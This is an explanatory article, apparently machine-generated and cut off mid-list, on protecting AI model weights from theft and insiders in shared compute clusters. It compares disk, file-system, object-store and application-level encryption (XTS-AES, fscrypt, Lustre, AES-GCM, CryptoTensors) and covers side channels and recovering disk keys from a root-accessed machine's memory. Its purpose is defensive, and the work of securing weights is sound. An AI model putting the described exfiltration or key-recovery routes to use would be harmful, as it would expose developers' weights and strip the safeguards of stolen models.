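# Protecting model weights from insiders and theft in shared compute clusters

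## What are model weights, and who can reach them in a shared cluster?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When someone sends a question to a large language model, software turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to compute a likely next word. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has them and knows the model's general design can run it. Companies that sell access to a model without publishing it therefore try to keep its weights secret.

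Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the machines that house them share storage, a network and a staff. A shared cluster is a group of such machines used by many people at once, including research teams, the engineers who keep the machines running and, in rented facilities, people from other companies. Many of these people can reach either the files that hold the weights or the machines that read them. Protecting the weights therefore requires both keeping strangers out and limiting what insiders can reach. Insiders are people with legitimate access to some part of the cluster, whether as employees, contractors or operators. Encryption is the standard tool for both jobs, but how much it helps depends a great deal on which insider is involved.

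### Why a copy is nearly as good as the original

Nearly all the expensive work of developing a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed security staff at AI companies, government specialists and other experts about weight theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model from scratch would take that computing power, the training data and the techniques the developer's researchers have accumulated. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how many layers it has and how they connect) and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many engineers at a company know the architecture, it is simple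 enough to memorise, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and the owner cannot take the copy back. The thief does not get the data, code or staff needed to make the next model, but does escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on security, says in the talk *Security* that anyone who holds the weights can also undo the model's safety training. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, although RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked.

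A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). This size is realistic, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) includes training tests on an internal model with two trillion parameters. Two terabytes fit on one portable drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second, running at full speed, can transfer them in under half an hour.

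RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. That advantage depends on large transfers being rare, and inside a training cluster they are routine, mostly because of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, usually with the optimizer's state, which is extra numbers the training procedure keeps for each weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for a full checkpoint, so the 2 TB model would produce checkpoints of 14 TB. Developers save checkpoints often because hardware fails often. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, Meta had 466 interruptions, about one every three hours, and 419 of them came from unexpected failures of chips or machines. Each save creates another copy of the weights, and a checkpoint from the last days of training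 is worth about as much to a thief as the finished model.

### The parts of a shared cluster

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described how such clusters are laid out in the first public draft of its Special Publication 800-239, published on July 27, 2026. The comment period ran until September 25, so details may still change. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones.

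People come in through the access zone, which has login machines, web portals and dedicated machines for moving data in and out. The management zone contains the user accounts, the logs and the scheduler, a program that decides which job runs on which machines. Slurm is a common scheduler in clusters built like supercomputers, and Kubernetes does similar work in cloud-style ones. The computing zone contains the hosts, which are ordinary computers with a processor, memory and an operating system. Each host has several accelerators attached. These are chips, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do the arithmetic for training a model and for inference, which means running the finished model. Fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and another fast network connects the racks.

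The storage zone includes the hosts' own drives and a shared file system, which appears on every host as if it were a local folder. It also includes an object store, which keeps each file as a single unit under an identifier and offers little beyond storing and retrieving it. Most organisations also keep backups, often in another building.

This layout descends from the supercomputers on which scientists run simulations, and Guo and Tomlinson devote much of the draft to the points where the two differ. Several of these bear on the weights:

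- AI data centres pack in far more accelerators, each with its own high-bandwidth memory, and during computation the weights sit in that memory. An older supercomputer has less of its valuable data in places that the host's operating system only partly oversees.
- They use number formats of lower precision, increasingly 8 bits per number. Stored that way, the 2 TB model would shrink to 1 TB.
- Object storage is the backbone, where supercomputers rely on parallel file systems.
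- The access zone includes a gateway that accepts requests from outside customers, and the storage systems exchange data with outside systems. Both put the public internet closer to the weights.
- Operators may divide a single accelerator among several tenants, the separate customers or teams that share the hardware.

The most obvious threats in the draft are model theft and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, since agents act on their own inside the cluster with the access their operators gave them. Other threats come from sharing. A tenant may break out of the container or virtual machine that confines its jobs and reach the host. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may find leftover data. Training across several sites sends traffic over long-distance links that an outsider could tap. Firmware, the software built into components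 beneath the operating system, can survive a complete reinstallation of the machine.

The draft lists threats without estimating how likely each one is or how much weight theft it would account for, so it is better evidence of which routes to the weights exist than of which ones thieves use. It leaves building security, the supply chain and personnel to companion work.

### The path of a checkpoint

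Suppose a training job on the 2 TB model crashes and the scheduler restarts it. Its many processes, typically one per accelerator, open the latest checkpoint, which appears as an ordinary folder in shared storage. In the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the program saves to a directory named by training step number on mounted storage, and each process writes its own part.

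Each of these parts is called a shard. The model has to be sharded because it doesn't fit on one accelerator. The weights alone would fill 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Each host reads its shards over the network into its own memory, then copies them over an internal connection into the memory of its accelerators, which do the computation. Inference begins with the same steps. *CloakLM* (2026), which deals with theft from inference services, describes weights that stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs and transfers between host and accelerator that are unencrypted.

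Weights leaving an accelerator for storage pass through a connection to the host that is orders of magnitude slower than the accelerator's own memory (*DataStates-LLM*, 2026), and several accelerators usually share it. To avoid leaving expensive chips idle, many systems first copy a checkpoint to a fast, nearby location and then move it to slower storage in the background while training continues. Han and colleagues' design uses three locations: the host's own memory, the memory of a neighbouring machine in the same rack, and remote storage such as the Lustre and Ceph file systems or Amazon's S3 object store. It keeps small, frequent updates in the two kinds of memory and sends complete snapshots on to remote storage. Their system is a prototype, tested on 16 accelerators and models of up to 40 billion parameters, but keeping snapshots in host memory is an older practice.

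After a single save, the same weights can therefore be in accelerator memory, in the memory of one or more hosts, in shared storage and, after the next nightly run, in a backup. People also make copies by hand. RAND warns of local copies that research teams make for convenience, checkpoints that someone forgot to delete after training, and temporary copies that became permanent. The security team may not know these copies exist, and a thief can steal the weights from whichever copy is least protected.

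Sharding makes theft only a little harder, even though no file contains the whole model. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, each shard records its position within the full weights, so that a cluster with a different arrangement of accelerators can load the checkpoint. This is useful to engineers whose hardware changes between runs, and equally useful to someone who has copied the folder and wants to load it elsewhere.

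### What encryption does

Encryption uses a short secret number, called a key, to turn readable data (plaintext) into data that looks like random noise (ciphertext). Anyone with the right key can turn the ciphertext back into plaintext, and nobody else can if the encryption method is sound.

Encrypting weights is useful mostly because a key is so much smaller than a model. Instead of guarding terabytes everywhere a copy is stored, an organisation can worry less about the copies and concentrate on guarding the key, which is commonly 32 bytes long. The key's small size also helps attackers. RAND discusses side channels, through which a spy infers data from a machine's power consumption, sound or radio emissions. Many experts consider these channels far too slow for stealing a whole model, but a key is small enough to leak through them, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs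 only the key.

Some forms of encryption hide data but don't detect changes to it, so an attacker can alter the ciphertext and make it decrypt to something different without setting off any warning. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by attaching a short check value computed with the key. If someone changes even one bit of the file, the check fails. This matters in a cluster because a person who cannot read a checkpoint may still be able to write to the location where it is stored.

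Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a drive, in an object store or in a backup. Data in transit is moving across a network. Data in use is in memory while a processor or accelerator works on it. Encrypting data at rest or in transit is routine, but protecting data in use is much harder because accelerators ordinarily compute on plaintext, so the weights must be decrypted first. Guo and Tomlinson point to confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation, as a way to protect the weights during use.

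A company that says it encrypts its weights at rest has told the public how it stores them on drives, but not which people can get the system to decrypt them.

### Six people and what they can reach

In a cluster without any encryption, only passwords, file permissions and locked doors protect the 2 TB model. Six kinds of people are worth distinguishing, because encryption affects their access very differently.

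Someone who takes a drive or a backup needs no account on the cluster and leaves no trace in its access logs. This might be a technician who pockets a supposedly failed disk, a courier, or the buyer of discarded equipment. RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Large storage systems commonly spread each file over many disks, so a single disk from the shared file system may hold only fragments of the weights. But a backup set, or a portable drive that a researcher once copied a checkpoint to, can hold all 2 TB intact.

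A storage administrator runs the shared file system, the object store or the backups. The administrator sets the file permissions that restrict other users, and can read every checkpoint, copy it elsewhere, alter it, delete it or restore an old one from a backup. None of this requires access to an accelerator or knowledge of AI. If a company rents its storage, the administrator may work for the cloud provider, and the company may never know who they are.

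Another user or tenant has a legitimate account for other work and cannot reach the weights if every setting is right and no software has a flaw. Both conditions fail fairly often. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches, over 11 percent of which involved an organisation disclosing its own information by mistake. It also describes how Microsoft exposed 38 TB of data in 2023 through an access token that granted more access than intended. A checkpoint folder that every account can read is the same error on a smaller scale. LeftoverLocals, a software flaw made public in January 2024, let a process on a shared machine read data that another process had left in a GPU's memory. *CloakLM* describes another route, the shared management network, over which a tenant with a valid login may be able to reach the host that serves someone else's model.

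Anyone with full administrator rights on a host, known as root access on Linux, the operating system of most clusters, can read the memory of any program on the machine, change the software that controls the accelerators, and act as any user who has a job there. One host's memory may contain only a few shards, so its connection to shared storage is usually more valuable to an attacker. Some file systems don't honour root privileges from a remote host, but someone with root access can take on the identity of the researcher whose job is running and open the checkpoint folder. People who administer the scheduler, or the system that installs software on the hosts, can often give themselves root access to every machine in the cluster. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who controls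 it may be able to gain access to the host.

A researcher whose jobs may load the weights does not have to bypass any access controls to copy them. The work requires reading the whole checkpoint, and a job that can read 2 TB into memory can ordinarily write 2 TB somewhere else. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to cut back on this. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with such access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that large unnecessary or impossible. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access to the files, which suggests that the number of people matters less if they can reach the weights only through software that tightly limits what they can do.

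The last of the six is the key custodian, who manages the system that will hold the encryption keys. In a cluster without encryption, this role gives no power over the weights. If the weights are encrypted, the custodian may be able to unlock every copy, but would also need access to the ciphertext to steal the model. RAND's interviewees were also uneasy about people in operations, legal or compliance departments who have emergency "break glass" access, in some cases to all of an organisation's relevant encryption keys. Some of these people have little technical training and are easier to fool than an engineer.

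In practice, one person may fill several of these positions. At a small laboratory, the storage administrator is quite likely to have root on the hosts and manage the keys too, so it makes little difference that the three jobs are formally separate.

An outsider who steals credentials gets the same access as the account's owner. A storage administrator's login would let the attacker read every checkpoint in the file system, while a password phished from an ordinary user would give only that user's access. Such credentials can be cheap to obtain. RAND mentions a criminal service that charged a $400 monthly subscription to send deceptive emails for its customers and could defeat some forms of multifactor authentication, the extra check on top of a password.

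## What does block-level encryption protect, and what does it leave open?

The easiest way to encrypt the 2 TB model is to encrypt the drives that hold it. A drive stores data in numbered sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes each, and software called the file system keeps track of which sectors belong to which file. Block-level encryption works beneath the file system. It encrypts every sector as it is written and decrypts it as it is read, normally with one key for the whole drive or volume (a stretch of storage that the system treats as a single drive). It has no information about files, users or permissions, so it cannot give one person access to a checkpoint while denying access to someone else.

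### From a locked drive to a readable checkpoint

Linux handles block-level encryption with dm-crypt, a part of the kernel (the core of the operating system). According to the project's page, *dm-crypt*, it creates a virtual drive on top of the real one. It encrypts data written to the virtual drive before storing it on the real one, and decrypts the data when it is read back. An administrator can put an ordinary file system on the virtual drive.

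dm-crypt needs a key but does not store one. Most administrators use it with LUKS, a format that reserves an area at the start of the drive for key material, and with cryptsetup, the program that sets up and opens such drives. As cryptsetup's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, LUKS allows several user keys for one volume key. The volume key encrypts the data, and each user's passphrase unlocks a separate encrypted copy of it.

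Suppose the 2 TB model is on a LUKS volume in a machine that someone has just switched on:

1. **Locked.** The drive holds ciphertext and the encrypted copies of the volume key. Nothing in the machine's memory can decrypt either.
2. **Unlocking.** An administrator types a passphrase, or a startup program supplies one. cryptsetup runs a deliberately slow calculation on the passphrase, to make guessing expensive, and uses the result to decrypt the volume key. It then passes the volume key to the kernel. From this point the key is in the machine's memory, and it stays there until someone closes the volume or turns the machine off.
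3. **Mounting.** The kernel makes the file system on the virtual drive available as a folder, say /checkpoints.
4. **Reading.** A training process opens a shard in that folder. The kernel checks the file's permissions, exactly as it would on an unencrypted machine. The file system looks up the sectors, dm-crypt fetches and decrypts them, and the process receives plaintext. The kernel usually keeps a plaintext copy in memory too, in case another process wants the same file.
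5. **Writing.** The process hands over plaintext, and dm-crypt encrypts it before it reaches the drive.

Nobody has to present a key for the last two steps. A cluster's storage runs day and night, so its volumes are unlocked nearly all the time.

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data in its own controller, with a key it generates internally. SNIA's *Storage Security* (2023), a technical paper from a storage industry association, explains that once an owner has set up such a drive, it needs a PIN at every start, which a separate key manager may supply. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Storage Encryption Technologies for End User Devices* points out that malware on the host cannot steal the encryption key, because the host never handles it. The host still receives plaintext from an unlocked drive. According to SNIA, the main specifications for these drives, Opal and Enterprise, address only the threat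 of someone removing a drive from its machine, which cuts the power, and later trying to read it.

With software encryption, it is safest to assume that anyone with root access can get the volume key. In *dm-crypt crypt_status reports key?* (2005), a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, one contributor saw little point in hiding the key from root, since somebody would just write a small program to recover it. On older LUKS volumes, a single command printed the key. On volumes in the newer LUKS2 format, the same command shows only a reference to a key store inside the kernel, according to the bug report *FAQ does not work for recovery of master key of LUKS2-formatted container*. Ordinary programs cannot read the key back from that store, but the key is still in memory. A reply in *Retrieve the Passphrase from RAM Memory*, a thread on the dm-crypt mailing list, suggests copying the machine's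 memory and trying every 256-bit piece of it as the key. The reply adds that memory chips hold their contents for some seconds after the power goes off, and longer if they are frozen.

An administrator with root access can already read the checkpoint files, and hardly needs the volume key for that. But the key gives lasting access, because changing the passphrases doesn't change the volume key. An administrator who kept a copy and then left the company could decrypt a drive stolen a year later.

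### How XTS-AES encrypts a sector

Most of these products encrypt with a method called XTS-AES. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, count Microsoft's BitLocker, cryptsetup and Opal drives among its users. AES, the most common encryption algorithm in storage, turns a block of 16 bytes into a different block of 16 bytes under a key. A sector of 4,096 bytes contains 256 such blocks. If software simply applied AES to each one, equal blocks of plaintext would give equal blocks of ciphertext all over the drive, and a long run of zeros would stand out. XTS avoids this by mixing in the block's position:

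    C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,   where   T = E_K2(N) · α^j

- P is a block of plaintext and C is the ciphertext that replaces it.
- E_K1 is AES encryption with the key K1, and E_K2 is AES encryption with another key, K2.
- ⊕, or XOR, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing with the same string twice restores the original.
- N is the sector's number, and j is the block's position in the sector, counting from 0.
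- α^j means multiplying by a constant, α, j times over. Each multiplication shifts the 128 bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, XORs the result with 10000111.
- T, called the tweak, is the result: 16 bytes that depend on the block's position and that nobody can compute without K2.

For block 3 of sector 1,000, the software encrypts the number 1,000 with K2 and performs the shift three times to get T. It XORs T into the plaintext, encrypts the result with K1, and XORs T in again. To decrypt, it computes the same T and reverses the other steps. American certification rules require K1 and K2 to differ. If they were equal, an attacker who could get one chosen block decrypted might be able to set other blocks in that sector to any value.

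Each 16-byte block encrypts to another 16-byte block, so sectors stay the same size and the 2 TB model still takes up 2 TB. Because T depends only on position, the software can decrypt any sector without reading the others. A host that needs one shard reads just that shard, and several processor cores can work on different sectors at once.

The fixed size also leaves no room for the check value that authenticated encryption attaches. The NIST document that approved XTS-AES, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), gives this as the reason the method does not authenticate data. If someone flips one bit of the ciphertext, the 16-byte block around it decrypts to random-looking bytes and the rest of the sector decrypts normally. At 2 bytes per weight, that corrupts eight weights, and the encryption layer reports no error. Copying ciphertext into a different sector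 also produces garbage, because T is different there. However, an old sector put back in its original place decrypts correctly, so someone who can write to the raw drive could return the whole volume to last week's state without the key.

Dworkin rates XTS-AES as more resistant to manipulation than the other approved methods that provide only confidentiality. Brož and Sedláček consider authenticated encryption a strong candidate for drives that have space for check values.

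Rewriting the same plaintext in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, because nothing in the formula changes between writes. A thief with one stolen drive learns nothing from this, but someone who can copy the encrypted volume repeatedly can compare the copies and see which 16-byte blocks have changed. If a job overwrote a checkpoint in place after retraining only some of the layers, the comparison would show roughly how much of the model was unchanged, though not the weights themselves. Brož and Sedláček think this attacker deserves more attention than the usual stolen-drive scenario gives it, since people often keep encrypted volumes in cloud storage.

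One key pair should also encrypt only a limited amount of data, because two blocks in different places may have the same value of P ⊕ T. An attacker who knows about such a match and can overwrite one of the blocks with new plaintext can use the resulting ciphertext to make the other block decrypt to a value of their choice. Brož and Sedláček estimate the probability of a match as the square of the number of blocks divided by 2^128. This is 2^-56 for 1 TiB (2^36 blocks) and 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, for 256 TiB (2^44 blocks).

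These odds are tiny, but the standard is becoming stricter. The 2018 edition allowed 2^64 blocks, a limit that NIST (2023) considered very difficult to reach. A draft from early 2025 proposed a maximum of between 2^36 and 2^44 blocks for each key pair. About twenty full checkpoints of 14 TB each would reach the higher limit, so a big shared store would need several key pairs. Brož and Sedláček objected that the change would put most existing products out of compliance and would not help against a thief who only steals a drive. NIST is now moving to the finished 2025 edition. On September 3, 2026, it released a draft revision of its own recommendation that clarifies the limits on data per key, with comments open until October 16 (NIST, *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices*, 2026).

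### Who can read an unlocked volume

Once an encrypted disk is unlocked, any process with permission to read a checkpoint gets plaintext, whether it is the training job, a backup program or malware running under a researcher's account. According to NIST's 2007 guide, full-disk encryption "provides no protection" once the machine has started, and the operating system alone has to guard the data. If someone has left the checkpoint folder readable by every account, another user can copy the weights as easily as from an unencrypted drive. Encryption also doesn't stop a researcher whose jobs are allowed to load the weights from copying them.

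Block-level encryption also doesn't protect files copied off the volume through the file system, because the system decrypts them as it reads them. A nightly backup that reads checkpoints this way receives plaintext, and unless the backup software encrypts it again, a courier carrying the backup tapes can read the checkpoints. A backup that copies the raw sectors from beneath the encryption layer contains only ciphertext. Restoring it requires the volume key, so the organisation has to keep a copy of the key somewhere it would survive the loss of the original volume.

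Block-level encryption protects a stolen drive about as well as encryption can, provided the thief doesn't also get the means of unlocking it. If a host keeps the passphrase for its encrypted volumes on an unencrypted startup disk, someone who steals the whole machine can unlock them. Encryption also makes old hardware easier to discard. Many self-encrypting drives can replace their internal key on command, which immediately makes everything on them unreadable, and a technician who pockets a failed encrypted disk can't read its data without the key. Encryption would have helped the companies in RAND's examples that threw out drives without destroying the data.

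*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends encrypting sensitive data at rest but advises against making storage encryption the main protection for its confidentiality, because the data is decrypted whenever anyone accesses it. That advice fits a shared cluster especially well, because many of the people who might steal the weights already have accounts on running machines.

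Some newer drives support Key Per I/O, a feature that lets the host choose which key the drive uses for each read or write. The drive holds the keys only while it has power. SNIA recommends this feature for drives that several tenants share, because each tenant can use keys that the others do not know. This stops one tenant from reading another's sectors, but any process that can use a tenant's keys still gets that tenant's plaintext.

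### Encryption on the storage server or on the host

Whether a storage administrator can read the weights depends on which machine encrypts them. In a shared file system such as Lustre, the storage servers manage the drives, so encryption beneath the file system normally happens on those servers. When a host requests a shard, the server decrypts it and sends it over the network in plaintext, unless something else encrypts the connection. The server's administrator can therefore read every checkpoint. Self-encrypting drives don't prevent this, because they return plaintext to the server.

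The storage system can instead offer a host a virtual drive over the network, and the host runs dm-crypt on it. The storage administrator then sees only ciphertext, along with which sectors the host reads and writes, and when. The administrator can still delete the volume, damage it or restore an old version, and XTS-AES will not detect the substitution.

This arrangement is awkward for checkpoints that thousands of hosts must load. Ordinary file systems assume that only one host writes to a drive, so sharing the volume requires a specialised file system, and every host needs the volume key. The arrangement also gives more power to anyone with root on a single host. A storage server that checks permissions can refuse that person other teams' files, but if the host has the volume key and direct access to the encrypted sectors, that person can bypass file permissions and decrypt the whole volume.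 Encryption by the host is much better suited to its local drives, where jobs often leave temporary copies of checkpoints.

Data that is encrypted both when it leaves the host and when it is stored on the drives can still be exposed in between. Compression and deduplication (storing repeated data only once) work poorly on ciphertext, so a storage system may decrypt the data it receives, shrink it and encrypt it again before writing it to the drives. SNIA warns that a rogue storage administrator could take a snapshot while the data is readable. The administrator could then steal model weights even though the host's users know their data left encrypted and an auditor would find the drives encrypted.

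### Coverage and cost

The main practical advantage of block-level encryption is that training software needs no changes, and researchers do not have to remember which files are sensitive. It also covers data that nobody thought of as a copy of the weights, including temporary files, logs, file names and the remains of deleted checkpoints. RAND's concern about forgotten copies therefore applies less to drives that encrypt everything, at least if the threat is theft of the drive. Swap space, where an operating system puts the contents of memory when it runs short, is protected only if it is on the encrypted volume. NIST's guide adds that some products skip sectors that hold only deleted data, so it is best to turn on encryption before the first checkpoint is saved.

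Because block-level encryption covers the whole volume, one failure can make every file on it unrecoverable. This happens if the volume key is lost, or if damage to the start of a LUKS drive destroys the encrypted copies of the key. Administrators therefore keep backups of that area, and a thief who obtains a backup still needs a passphrase.

Software encryption takes processor time on every read and write. NIST's guide described the delay as marginal and noticeable mainly with particularly large files, but it covered the laptops and desktops of 2007, and checkpoints are very large files. If the processor encrypts more slowly than the drives can write, encryption limits the speed of every save. Systems that write checkpoints to disk in the background can hide much of this delay from the accelerators, as long as each save finishes before the next begins. The delay is harder to hide when loading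 a checkpoint after a crash, because training cannot resume until the weights have loaded. cryptsetup includes a speed test, but it measures encryption only in memory, so operators have to time real saves and restarts on their own hardware. Self-encrypting drives avoid most of this overhead because they encrypt data in their own circuits instead of on the host's processor.

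## What does file-level encryption add, and which design suits a shared cluster?

File-level encryption encrypts each file, or each part of a file, separately and can use a different key for each. An organisation can then let one team's jobs open one model's checkpoints and nothing else in the same storage, which is impossible with a single key for the whole volume. The encryption can run in the file system on each host, in the object store, or in the program that saves the checkpoint. This choice determines which machines handle plaintext, and therefore which administrators can read the weights.

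### Encryption in the host's file system

Linux has a file-encryption library called fscrypt. Several file systems use it, including ext4, a common choice for local drives. A user marks an empty directory as encrypted and supplies a master key. From then on, the kernel encrypts every file that anyone creates in that directory or below it.

The Linux kernel documentation's page *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* explains how the kernel derives a separate key for each file from one master key. When a program creates a file, the kernel generates a random 16-byte number and stores it with the file. It then computes the file's key by applying a one-way function to this number and the master key. Someone who obtains one file's key can decrypt that file, but cannot use the key to recover the master key or the keys of other files.

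By default, the kernel encrypts file contents with XTS-AES, as most encrypted drives do. fscrypt has no authenticated mode, again because check values would not fit in fixed-size blocks. It encrypts file names but leaves sizes, permissions and timestamps readable. Someone who sees checkpoint shards adding up to 14 TB can guess that the model has about a trillion parameters, and can tell from the timestamps how often the developer saves.

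Adding the master key unlocks the directory for the whole machine, including users who never had the key. Any other account with permission to read a checkpoint gets plaintext. The kernel documentation's justification is that once the key is in the kernel, only the kernel's own code protects the data, so an extra check tied to the key would largely duplicate file permissions.

An attacker with root access can copy any file whose key is in use, and usually the key as well. Some hardware can protect the key by giving the kernel only a wrapped (encrypted) form of it, which becomes useless once the machine is off. An attacker who copies the wrapped key can't use it to decrypt a drive stolen later.

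Removing the master key locks the files again, but the kernel cannot lock a file that a program still has open, and decrypted data may remain in freed memory. However, root access does not help an attacker decrypt files whose key was absent from the machine for the whole attack. Loading keys onto a host only for the jobs that need them therefore gives a cluster some protection.

### Shared file systems that encrypt on the host

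fscrypt protects more in a shared file system, because the host can encrypt data before sending it to the storage servers. Lustre's developers added this in 2020. Buisson (2020), in *Documentation for client-side encryption*, explains that Lustre's servers never receive the keys and never encrypt or decrypt anything. Even an attacker who could read all of a server's memory would get only ciphertext. CephFS, the shared file system of the Ceph storage project, works the same way. According to Ceph's documentation, all encryption happens on the host, and the servers do not have the master keys.

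Encrypting files on the client keeps the weights from the storage administrator, who can still see some information about the files. Lustre encrypts data in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so even a last page holding a single byte becomes a full page of ciphertext. The host must therefore tell the server the file's true length, according to Buisson's slides on the design. File names were also readable until Lustre 2.15 introduced name encryption (Buisson, 2022, *Lustre Client Encryption*). Without the key, a user can still list the directory, with scrambled names, and delete files if the permissions allow it.

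File-level encryption also complicates backups. In 2020, Lustre had no way to back up and restore encrypted files without the key, and Buisson (2023), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, still listed access to the raw encrypted data as a limitation. Without that access, a backup machine needs the master key and receives plaintext, so an attacker could steal the weights from there too.

Encryption also disables direct I/O, which moves data between a program and storage without passing through the kernel's cache. Programs that save large checkpoints may rely on it for speed. For encrypted files, Lustre uses the cache instead, which is slower. Moving an existing checkpoint into an encrypted directory may also leave plaintext on the drive, because the usual command copies the file and then deletes the original.

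IBM Storage Scale, formerly called GPFS, is another shared file system for large clusters. It can encrypt either on the hosts or on the storage servers (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024, *IBM Storage Scale*). When the hosts encrypt, each file has its own data key. Storage Scale wraps the data key with one or more wrapping keys and stores the wrapped key beside the file, while a separate key server holds the wrapping keys. If several keys wrap a data key together, a host needs all of them to open the file.

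IBM's *Encryption* page, written for an older version, claims that encryption protects against stolen disks and against unprivileged users in a multi-tenant cluster. It states that encryption cannot stop deliberate malicious acts by a cluster administrator and does not replace file permissions. In IBM's *Preparation for encryption*, the client that receives wrapping keys represents a group of machines, so the key server cannot give a key to one researcher and refuse it to another on the same host.

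### Encryption in the object store

Object stores commonly encrypt data on their own servers. The store receives a checkpoint in plaintext, encrypts it, and decrypts it for anyone whose request passes the access checks. Against a dishonest operator, this is little better than encrypted drives, because the operator's software handles the plaintext. It can still help if the store must get each object's key from a separate key service, because a user mistakenly given read access to the storage would then also need permission to use the key.

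The customer has to encrypt the weights before upload to keep the operator from seeing them. An IBM Redbooks paper on the DS8000, a storage system for large organisations, describes a feature that automatically encrypts data before sending it to cloud storage. The data stays encrypted until it comes back, so the cloud operator sees only the ciphertext, the objects' names, sizes and upload times, and a record of who fetched them.

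Object names can reveal information, because the store needs them to find the objects and doesn't normally encrypt them. For example, a checkpoint called "trillion-step-120000" reveals the project and its progress. The customer can use random names instead and keep an encrypted list of what they refer to, although losing the list would make the checkpoints hard to find.

### Encryption by the program that saves the checkpoint

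If the training program encrypts its shards before writing them, the file system, the storage servers and the backup software all receive ciphertext, so backups and other copies made through the file system stay encrypted. File sizes and timestamps remain visible, and so do file names unless the program disguises them. The program also controls the layout of its files, so it can leave room for the check values that authenticated encryption needs.

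AES-GCM is a widely used form of authenticated encryption. A program normally divides a large file into chunks and encrypts each one separately. Every chunk needs a nonce, a 12-byte number that must never repeat under the same key. The calculation for one chunk is:

    C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(N ‖ i+1)
    tag = GHASH_H(A, C) ⊕ E_K(N ‖ 1),   where   H = E_K(0)

- P_i is the chunk's i-th block of 16 bytes, counting from 1, and C_i is the ciphertext that replaces it.
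- E_K is AES encryption under the key K.
- N is the nonce, and ‖ joins it to a 4-byte counter.
- A is extra data that the tag protects but the method does not encrypt, such as the chunk's position in the file.
- GHASH multiplies A and the ciphertext blocks by different powers of H, using a special arithmetic on 128-bit strings, and adds up the results.
- The tag is the 16-byte check value.

AES encrypts a series of counters, rather than the plaintext itself, to make a stream of random-looking bytes. XORing the plaintext with that stream produces the ciphertext. Before using a chunk, the reader recomputes its tag and compares it with the original. If anyone has changed the ciphertext, the nonce or the extra data, the two tags will almost certainly differ.

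Two chunks encrypted with the same key and nonce would get the same keystream. XORing their ciphertexts would cancel it out, so an attacker who had the plaintext of one chunk could compute the plaintext of the other. Reusing the nonce would also help the attacker find the hash key H and forge authentication tags.

Random nonces can collide, so NIST allows at most 2^32 encryptions, about 4.3 billion, under one key. Encrypting a 14 TB training checkpoint in chunks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) takes 14 × 10^12 / 4,096, or about 3.4 billion, encryptions. That is 80 percent of the limit, so encrypting a second checkpoint of that size under the same key would exceed it.

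Larger chunks solve this. With 1 MiB chunks, the same checkpoint needs only about 13 million encryptions, and one key would last for over 300 checkpoints. Storing a nonce and a tag for every chunk would take 0.4 GB instead of 96 GB. To get a few bytes, a program must read and check a whole mebibyte, but training jobs mostly read long stretches anyway.

The program can also generate a new key for each file. If it divides the checkpoint into 8,000 shards of 1.75 GB, it uses each key to encrypt only about 430,000 chunks, even if the chunks are as small as 4 KiB. It can then use the chunk's number as the nonce, which rules out chance collisions. But it must never overwrite a chunk under the same key, because that would reuse the nonce.

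Tags on individual chunks don't reveal whether someone with write access has cut off the end of a shard or replaced the whole shard with an older version, because every remaining tag is still valid. To detect these changes, the program can sign a list of the shards in each checkpoint, with their lengths and tags. It also needs a trustworthy record of which checkpoint is the latest, since an old checkpoint with its old list would pass these checks.

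### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a file format that encrypts weights in this way. It extends Safetensors, a popular format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, shape, number format and file position of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's matrix of weights). A program can read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the entire file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately.

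When saving, the software generates a random data key for each tensor, encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, and wraps the data key with a master key. The nonce, tag and wrapped key go into the header, so each encrypted tensor is exactly as long as the original and the tensors keep their relative positions. The header also contains directions for finding the keys, rules about who may use them, and a digital signature over the header. Because the signature covers the tags, an attacker who swaps one tensor for another would also have to forge the signature.

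Loading works as follows:

1. The loader reads the header. If there is no key information in it, the loader treats the file as an ordinary Safetensors file.
2. It fetches the signing key from the location that the header gives, and verifies the signature.
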